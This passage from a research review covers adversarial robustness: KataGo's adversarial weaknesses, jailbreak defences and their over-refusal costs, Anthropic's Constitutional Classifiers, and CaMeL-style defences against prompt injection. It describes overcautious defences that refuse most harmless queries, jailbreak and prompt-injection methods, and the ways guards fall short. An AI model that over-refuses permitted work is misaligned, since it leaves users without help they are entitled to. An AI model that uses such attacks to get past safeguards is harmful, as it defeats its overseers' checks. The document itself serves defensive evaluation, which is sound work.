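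Memorisation explains these reconstructions less well than it explains membership inference. Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels so that a network could only memorise them. The network got 99.6% of its training pictures right and 0.1% of new ones, but reconstruction failed. Membership inference should be easy against such a network, at least for someone who knows the shuffled labels. In another test, they deleted more than 97% of the pixels in each training picture. Reconstruction still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for an undefended network of similar accuracy. A claim that a network protects privacy should therefore specify which attack it protects against.

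All the networks that Torp and colleagues compared had accuracy at or near 0% against alterations of 8/255, and the radii that separated them were smaller than one step in an 8-bit image file. Differences among such fragile networks are weak evidence about networks that withstand much larger changes, so they lend only weak support to Torp and colleagues' suggestion that robust networks may be inherently worse for privacy.

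### Direction and strength of the side effects

All these side effects are associations measured in particular models, and other robust classifiers may not show them. The results on transfer, new photographs and classes come from networks available in 2020, so they are not estimates for current models. The 2026 study adds support for a conflict between robustness and privacy, but doesn't repeat the 2019 membership inference tests.

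| Quality | Direction of effect in robust networks | Strength of evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new tasks | Usually better, by 5.2 points on average with fixed features and 0.8 with full training | Good for the networks tested, with 12 tasks and repeated runs | Needs a suitable radius for each task; a radius of 3 often made transfer worse |
| Accuracy on new photographs | Little or no benefit beyond what clean accuracy predicts | Strong for ImageNet models of the time, with 204 compared | Some exceptions for video frames and artistic depictions |
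| Equal performance across classes | Wider gaps in percentage points | Moderate, with two picture collections, several defences and a proof for a simplified model | Classes of objects, not groups of people; adjusted training narrows the gaps |
| Hiding who was in the training data | Worse, though only slightly for some defences | Moderate, with six defences and three picture collections | Attacker knows the training radius and uses the best threshold |
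| Resisting reconstruction of faces | Probably worse, because privacy rose as robustness fell | Moderate for the link in fragile networks, weak for highly robust ones | Attacker has full access; link seen only at tiny radii and for some privacy defences |

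## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Strong general performance does not necessarily make a system hard to attack. The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

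### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The network learned by playing against itself. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

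In this threat model, the attacker has no special moves. It can query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it cannot see the network's parameters, and KataGo does not learn from the games. The attacker trained by playing frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to beat KataGo in particular.

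One attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to end the game too early. The researchers added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But another attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The ring attack also worked against KataGo without the patch:

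| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes positions in which KataGo still missed the right move after a billion visits.

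The attacker was trained with 14% as much computing as KataGo, but it did not become a good Go player. *Human games*, another page on the site, reports that a novice on the team beat it convincingly. In that game the attacker was predicting KataGo's moves instead of a person's, although the team doubts that better predictions would have helped it win.

People can copy the attack. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, when the world's strongest professional, Shin Jinseo, played KataGo in an official match in 2026, he received a two-stone head start and extra time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms.

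### Why average strength hides the weakness

Playing strength is an average over opponents, while robustness depends on the worst one. If W(o) is a program's chance of beating opponent o, then

average strength = E[ W(o) ] over the opponents it normally meets

worst-case strength = min of W(o) over all the opponents an attacker could train

Suppose a ring decides one ordinary game in 10,000, and the program loses every such game. Fixing this fault would raise its average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice in match results. But an opponent who can create a ring in 90% of games will win about 90% of the time. The opponent has many chances to do this because each side makes half the moves.

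Tseng, McLean and colleagues suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that self-play may leave such faults in place. A program that only plays an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way may have little incentive to explore unusual positions.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the attacker, so the players do not fit a single ranking. Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, partly because Go is a contest between opponents, so good average results should predict good worst-case results. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

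Go also lacks the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues constructed for classifiers. A perfect Go player would be strong both on average and in the worst case, so KataGo's weakness is not a necessary consequence of its strength.

### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network with 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

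Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In iterated adversarial training, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. They also built a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks like KataGo's, which work outwards from small neighbourhoods, learn a local rule that fails on large groups of stones. The transformer program reached roughly the level of top human players.

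The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defended program | Program's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| Same program, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of iterated training | 65,536 | 42% |
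| Same program, different attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row found a weakness that did not involve rings. The others used new versions of the ring attack, which look only slightly different to people and are about as easy for them to defend against as before. Switching to a transformer network did not remove the weakness either. The original attacker, which had never trained against the transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

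The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the iterated defence at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the second row won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Still, the attackers that reached 91% and 81% needed at most about 6% of the computing used to train the programs they beat.

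After nine rounds, the defended KataGo could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so a test against those attackers alone would have made the defence look successful. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found a similar problem with other AI agents. When six defended agents faced 432 trained attackers, the strongest 5% of attackers differed widely between defences. Both results support Carlini and colleagues' advice to design attacks for each defence.

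The same caution applies to the hybrid network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Combining convolutional and transformer layers made the program stronger and reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the reduction was measured on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and Tseng and colleagues found that a fixed attack is easy to defend against.

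Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The bottleneck in their iterated defence was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies a related method to language models, training an attacker and a defender together. The defenders became steadily better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. The tests used attacks held out from training, but a new attacker trained against the finished model could still beat it, as happened with the Go defences.

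### Robustness tests that track general capability

KataGo is one program in one game, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for a relationship between capability and robustness across many models. The title is their term for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

For language models, they first calculated a capability score from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found PC₁, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most:

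capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy to measure capability.

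| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions chosen because they fooled older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, changed words and other alterations | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts written by people to get harmful help | −31.4% |
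| TAP | Jailbreak prompts written by another language model | −42.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks with a string of text found using gradients | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | ImageNet pictures altered by up to 8/255 | −41.8% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help it should refuse. Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on fixed tests tend to correlate with capability, whereas scores on jailbreaks and gradient-based attacks do not. However, their jailbreak prompts were also fixed, since the attackers had prepared them on other models. The difference may instead come from how the tests are scored. A model passes ANLI by answering correctly, which a more capable model is more likely to do, but it passes a jailbreak test by refusing.

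The negative jailbreak correlations are weak evidence that capability makes models easier to attack. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in twenty, and only the TAP result falls outside that range.

The negative result for projected gradient descent also seems to conflict with RobustBench, where the most robust ImageNet models were more accurate than average. Ren and colleagues tested 63 adversarially trained models at twice the RobustBench radius. If those models were trained at different radii, the ones trained for large changes may have had the lowest clean accuracy and the best resistance to this attack.

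A test can track capability closely and still be a poor measure of robustness as a separate property. Suppose model A answers 60% of ordinary questions correctly and 54% after someone alters them, while model B scores 90% and 72%. The alterations spoil a fifth of B's correct answers but only a tenth of A's. B still scores higher on the altered questions, but only because it answered more of the original questions correctly.

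Higher scores on AdvGLUE may reflect greater general capability rather than greater robustness. Ren and colleagues found that capability had a correlation of 65.5% with scores on the benchmark's altered questions and 61.7% with scores on the originals. A higher score is still useful to someone who wants more correct answers, but a developer who reports it as progress on robustness should show an improvement beyond what greater capability would produce. Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of new safety tests report the correlation with capability, though they add that a low correlation does not prove that a test is good.

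### Larger models and attack success

Studies from 2025 and 2026 often use a model's number of parameters as a rough stand-in for capability. Their findings conflict on whether larger models resist attacks better.

Three studies of jailbreaks found that larger models were not reliably more resistant overall. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found a rank correlation of only +0.11 between model size and attack success. For two attacks that use meaningful text, larger models did worse, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50, possibly because they understood the attacker's instructions better. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models from eight vendors with attacks spread over several turns of conversation and found a correlation of −0.12.

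*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a stronger correlation of −0.64, with larger models being more robust. With only seven models, though, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 12% of the time. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 18.4% of the time against a Llama model with 8 billion, so size cannot explain most of that difference.

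*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that scores the quality of answers. The middle size, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as the model got larger.

Model size helped more in tests that resemble the fixed benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' study. For image classifiers, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters lowered attack success by about 13 percentage points. That figure is an average over six tests, including random changes, masks and standard collections of degraded or unusual pictures. Most of these tests do not involve searching for a particular model's weaknesses.

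*FLUKE* (2025) tested three Llama models on altered mathematics questions. As model size rose from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the paper's measure of lost robustness fell from 10% to 2% for spelling changes, but only from 22% to 18% for changes involving negation.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 language models on prompts containing examples with false labels. Models that scored below 70% with correct labels tolerated almost no false ones. Among more capable models, tolerance generally increased with size and related measures of capacity. This kind of robustness therefore seems to require some basic ability, but that ability does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who can search for other weaknesses.

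Part of the disagreement may come from measuring only whether an attack succeeds. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also measured how much computing the attacker needed. Breaking larger Qwen2.5 models took up to 20 times as much computing with GCG and 2.8 times as much with another method, but the success rates stayed similar. Greater size could therefore stop an attacker with limited computing while giving little protection against one with enough to keep trying.

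## Jailbreak defences and the usefulness of language models

An image classifier has one correct label for each picture, whether or not the picture has been altered, so clean and robust accuracy both measure how often it gives that label. A language model, however, should help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, so a jailbreak defence can fail either by letting harmful requests through or by refusing harmless ones.

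A single accuracy figure that combines missed jailbreaks with refusals of harmless requests is misleading. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak. A model that answers everything then handles 99.9% of requests correctly. A defence that blocks 99% of jailbreaks but also refuses 1% of harmless requests handles only 99% correctly, so it scores lower than the model that blocks no attacks. A useful evaluation measures at least how many attacks the defence blocks, how many harmless requests it refuses, how well the protected model still performs its tasks, and how much computing the defence uses.

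### Refusing harmless questions

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures it with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, alarming meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others concern violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters.

Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 harmful questions by changing harmless ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) became one about killing a person. These questions help identify models that answer every harmless request only because they never refuse anything. Röttger and colleagues do not consider them a full safety test.

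Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. It fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. A small Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions, but it also answered even the most dangerous ones. A safety prompt made it safer but raised its full refusals of harmless questions to 9.6%. GPT-4 did well on both sets, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless questions and all but one of the harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the unnecessary refusals to models reacting too strongly to particular words.

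XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate. A model could therefore have no over-refusal and still be useless.

### Eleven defences on small open models

In July 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared 11 jailbreak defences on all four measures. They added each defence to six small open models released in 2024: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen2, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The defences work in four ways:

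- PPL measures how improbable the wording of a prompt is and rejects prompts above a limit.
- LlamaGuard and Self-Exam check the model's answer before the user sees it.
- SmoothLLM and Retokenization alter the prompt to disrupt an attack, and SmoothLLM runs the model several times.
- Self-Defend, Intention Analysis, PriorityGoal, ICD, Self-Reminder and Self-Paraphrase make the model examine or restate the request, or give it extra safety instructions or examples.

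The table shows the results for Mistral. "Ordinary queries" are everyday requests from the Open Assistant collection. The maths column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems, and the health column gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Time is relative to the undefended model.

| Defence | Harmful prompts accepted | Harmless XSTest prompts fully refused | Ordinary queries fully refused | Maths | Health | Time |
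|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% | 42% | 1.0 |
| PPL | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% | 42% | 1.1 |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 55% | 14% | 1.0 |
| Self-Exam | 25.6% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 55% | 42% | 1.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 44% | 41% | 6.1 |
| Retokenization | 25.5% | 12.9% | 29.0% | 32% | 13% | 0.7 |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% | 10% | 1.1 |
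| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1% | 24% | 0.8 |
| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 48% | 16% | 0.8 |
| ICD | 35.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 54% | 43% | 0.7 |
| Self-Reminder | 27.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 54% | 37% | 0.8 |
| Self-Paraphrase | 31.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 32% | 8% | 1.5 |

Self-Defend blocked almost every harmful prompt with little overhead, but it made Mistral nearly useless. The model fully refused four out of five harmless XSTest prompts and two thirds of ordinary queries, and its maths score fell from 55% to 1%. On Gemma, Self-Defend cut the share of harmful prompts accepted from 11.1% to zero but raised full refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 6.4% to 53.2%. Only two other defences clearly reduced the number of harmful prompts that Mistral accepted, and both greatly reduced its accuracy in at least one subject.

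Over-refusal and task performance need separate tests. LlamaGuard hardly increased refusals on XSTest or among ordinary queries and left the maths score unchanged, but accuracy fell from 42% to 14% on health questions and from 24% to 9% on law questions. With PPL, scores on maths, health and law did not change, but the system fully refused 43.3% of ordinary queries. This may be because exam questions are worded more predictably than everyday messages.

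Results for one model do not carry over to another. Self-Defend left Llama's maths score unchanged at 81% but wiped out Mistral's. PriorityGoal was the best defence for DeepSeek, lowering its acceptance of harmful prompts from 18.1% to 7.5%. With Llama, it raised acceptance from 7.5% to 25.6% and cut the maths score from 81% to 8%. Zhang and colleagues give task scores for only three of the six models, and they warn that large commercial models may behave differently.

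Some of their advice does not fit these results. They call rule-based defences such as PPL "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because such defences preserve task scores and add little overhead. An assistant that refuses more than 40% of ordinary queries is a poor default, particularly when its defence blocks only one more harmful prompt in 200.

### Checking the prompt counts

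Zhang and colleagues describe XSTest as having 250 unsafe and 200 safe prompts, but the original has 200 unsafe and 250 safe. Their results show that they used the original sets and swapped the numbers only in the text. With Self-Defend, for instance, Qwen2 accepted 0.5% of the unsafe prompts, which is exactly one in 200, while one in 250 would be 0.4%. Mistral refused 80.8% of the safe prompts, which is 202 out of 250.

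The number of ordinary queries is less certain. The text gives 1,000, but the reported percentages differ by multiples of about 0.4 points, as they would with roughly 250 queries. Some partial-refusal figures are also inconsistent. Self-Defend's full and partial refusals on Qwen2 add up to 106%, so the partial figure there must include the full refusals. The full-refusal figures do not have this problem, so they are safer to compare.

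A more serious limitation is that the study evaluates jailbreak defences but bases its safety scores on plainly worded harmful questions. PPL was designed to catch attacks with unnatural wording, which these questions lack, and SmoothLLM also targets disguised attacks. Their poor scores are therefore weak evidence of how they perform against those attacks.

### The same defences under jailbreak attacks

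Another comparison, in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did use jailbreaks, testing the same version of Mistral against seven attack methods. An automated judge decided whether each response was safe, and GPT-4.1 rated the quality of answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5.

| Defence | Safe responses under jailbreak attack | Maths | Answer quality |
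|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 49% | 4.38 |
| SmoothLLM | 26.2% | 15% | 3.76 |
| RobustAligned | 47.4% | 2% | 2.64 |
| Backtranslation | 75.1% | 44% | 4.02 |
| SelfEval | 93.6% | 48% | 4.12 |
| SafeProbing | 98.2% | 49% | 4.33 |

SafeProbing, the team's own defence, repeatedly checks the model's text as the model writes it. It stops the answer if the model would be too likely to call that text illegal and unethical. SafeProbing refused 11 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 57 for Backtranslation and 193 for RobustAligned, which was far worse than SafeProbing on every measure. These results show that blocking more attacks need not make a model less useful.

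However, all seven attack methods are older than SafeProbing. The Go programs in the previous section resisted old attackers and then lost to new ones, so SafeProbing's score of 98.2% may not hold against new attacks.

The two studies also got different results for the same published defence, called SelfEval or Self-Exam, in which a model checks its own answer for harm. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it barely changed the share of harmful prompts that Mistral accepted. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of safe responses to plain harmful requests from 44.4% to 91.3%. The teams used different prompts and judges, and they may have set up the method differently. Claims about a named defence therefore need to specify the model, settings and test.

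### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used real conversations to measure the drawbacks of its defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two additional language models that guard the main one. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, from which a language model generates training examples for both guards.

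The paper's summary combines results from two systems. The first, a prototype, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all questions in that area. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had submitted a method that answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which Sharma and colleagues call impractical.

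The second system covered only chemical weapons and was tested only against automated attacks. It refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without the guards. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It also increased computing costs by 23.7%. These low figures for added refusals and computing costs therefore do not describe the system that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

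Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved training method to the prototype's wider subject area. The resulting system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better than the prototype on a sample of the testers' old prompts. But the testers never attacked this version, so they had no chance to adapt to it.

### How a two-stage screen helps

In January 2026 Anthropic reported a design that needs less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems, all covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question, which makes a harmful answer harder to disguise. Compute is given relative to the previous type of guard. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail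 an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final two-stage system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Engineers who want a single classifier to catch more attacks have to lower the level of suspicion at which it refuses, so it also refuses more harmless requests. In a two-stage screen, a classifier that needs little computing checks everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a better one, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but does not turn a user away, so engineers can make that stage very sensitive.

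If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share r, then

average cost = c₁ + r · c₂

In the earlier two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. Average compute was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times what running the second classifier on everything would require. An attack can still succeed if either classifier misses it, because the second checks only the exchanges that the first flags. In testing, this system had almost the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities as the single exchange classifier and used less than a fifth as much compute, although part of the reduction came from a newer classifier model and more efficient software.

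The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe calculates a weighted sum of numbers that Claude produces anyway while writing, so it costs almost nothing. It passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, and the system refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that looked suspicious ended in a refusal. The second stage makes its decision on a combined score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

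In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe combined with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which suggests a reduction of almost 90%, but the two systems cover different subject areas. The reduction is about a third when compared with the 0.073% they measured for their own version of the previous generation. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The two papers' cost figures also use different baselines, since the 23.7% from 2025 is relative to the cost of running Claude and the 3.5% is relative to the cost of the previous guards.

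### What the robustness claim covers

According to the 2026 paper's summary, "no attack on this system successfully elicited responses to all eight target queries" in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The testers found no such attack in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts on the guards around one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this does not prove that none exists. All eight queries concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the result provides no evidence about other kinds of harm, such as help with fraud.

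The requirement to answer all eight questions matters because testers found one attack that answered more than five in at least half the detail. It must have answered six or seven, since no attack answered all eight at that level. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of target questions. An attack that answers six or seven of eight could meet that definition without contradicting the claim in the summary.

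"Comparable in detail" also has a technical meaning. A language model checks each answer against a list of expected points, and the answer passes if it scores at least half as high as one from an unguarded model. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that testers could score well with long answers that were less useful than they looked. Jailbreaks can also make a model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks. An attack that passes this test may therefore give an attacker less help than its score suggests, but testers who fail it may still have extracted something harmful.

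Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but the vulnerability counts are too small to establish this. If high-risk vulnerabilities turned up at random and at the same rate as in the earlier two-stage system, 198,000 queries would produce one or none about half the time. Even at the previous generation's higher rate, this would happen about 12% of the time.

According to a footnote, nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the earlier two-stage system to answer all the questions, but experts outside the programme did. They needed considerable effort and automated tools. The paper does not say whether the same experts attacked the final version. In later testing, four attacks also got past the previous generation of guards and drew answers to all the target questions in at least half the normal detail.

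The guards also depend on the software that connects them to the model. During the 2025 tests, one attack seemed to succeed on every question until the team found a programming error that had let up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text) reach the tester after the guard had triggered.

### What a low refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate of 0.05% means one refusal for every 2,000 queries. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the rate is not the share of harmless queries refused. It also counts only refusals by the guards, not requests that Claude itself declines.

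A low average refusal rate across all traffic can hide a much higher rate among specialists. Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 chemical-weapons guards on harmless chemistry questions. The guards wrongly flagged 1.5% of those from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, which contains graduate-level problems. In 1,000 chemistry-related conversations with real users, Claude refused 3.6% on its own and the guards blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added in general traffic. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

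If one query in 1,000 were a graduate-level chemistry question and the guards refused 26% of these, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.026 percentage points, but chemists would find the system unreliable for their work. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but do not say how often.

The refusal rate also does not measure the quality of the remaining answers. Unlike some of the defences tested on Mistral, Anthropic's guards do not rewrite the user's prompt, so the answers they let through should be as good as before. But LlamaGuard also only checks answers, and Mistral's accuracy on health questions still fell by two thirds with it in place. A buyer who wants to use a guarded model in medicine or chemistry would need to test it on questions from that field, with the guards on and off,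 and count both refusals and correct answers.

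## AI agents with a proven limit on their actions

The evidence for Anthropic's guards comes from testing. AI agents are language models that can act through tools such as email, files and payment systems. Some of them come instead with a proof that an outsider can cause only a limited set of actions. The proof does not cover the quality of the agent's work.

In a prompt injection, text planted in a web page or an email can make an unprotected agent forward private files. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or add a program that looks for them, but attackers adapt. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues got past more than a dozen such defences.

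### A plan made before reading

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the notes of Monday's meeting and email the summary to Anna. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides this job between two language models and some ordinary software:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to Anna.
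2. The software runs the program and keeps the notes where the planning model cannot see them.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to email or any other tool.
4. The software checks its security rules and sends the summary.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if its choice and order of actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The plan can contain branches, such as adding the next meeting to the calendar if the notes mention one. Someone who edits the notes could then trigger a calendar entry by inserting a date, but could not make the agent do anything outside the plan.

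The software also tracks provenance by labeling each piece of data with its origin and the people who may read it. A result inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted file counts as untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A rule for outgoing mail would stop the agent from sending that summary to Anna, even though sending it was part of the plan.

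### A guarantee that holds for a false summary

Suppose an outsider has edited the meeting notes. The agent will not delete files, make a payment or write to a stranger, because the plan contains none of these actions and names Anna as the only recipient. But the outsider can add a sentence claiming that the board approved a budget, and the summary may repeat it. Planted text can also take over the quarantined model, letting the outsider control the whole summary. The agent then sends Anna the outsider's text in the user's name, which its guarantee does not rule out.

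The summary can also be wrong without an attack, for instance if the model leaves out the main decision or invents one. Kolluri and colleagues say that their guarantees do not cover hallucinations or misread tasks. In tests without attacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for similar machines or dates when they could not find data for the requested ones. The agent that had requested the data was following a program written in advance, so it could use the substitute data without noticing.

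The guarantee also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that the labels are right. It therefore doesn't cover instructions hidden in a tool's description. The software that implements the proof can contain errors too, like the rounding errors in robustness certificates. Peters-Gill and colleagues report one that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking. A program might set "urgent" to "no" and change it to "yes" if the notes mention a deadline. If they don't, "urgent" can keep its trusted label even though its value now depends on the notes.

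### Tasks lost and approvals saved

Most studies of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. Testers measure utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes, both with and without planted instructions. They also measure the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Both measures are needed under attack because an agent can ignore a planted instruction and still fail to finish the user's task.

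In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 41.5% to zero but also halved utility, from 61.9% to 30.9%. Hu and colleagues allowed fewer retries than CaMeL's default, and CaMeL's designers had reported a utility of about 35%.

Some tasks don't suit a plan made in advance. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list that arrived by email, the right actions depend on text that the planning model may not be given. Software repair is even harder. Hu and colleagues tested an agent on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming faults, and treated the bug reports as untrusted. With strict separation, the part of the agent that could change the code received no information from the report. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed none of the faults.

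According to Kolluri and colleagues, designs of this type have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the comparison behind such figures is unfair, because it ignores how often a person has to step in. Many commercial agents ask the user to approve every action with consequences. Earlier studies compared protected agents that got no such help with undefended ones that, in effect, had unlimited approvals. Kolluri and colleagues therefore propose counting the approvals, and reporting

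TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each / all tasks

where TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anyone.

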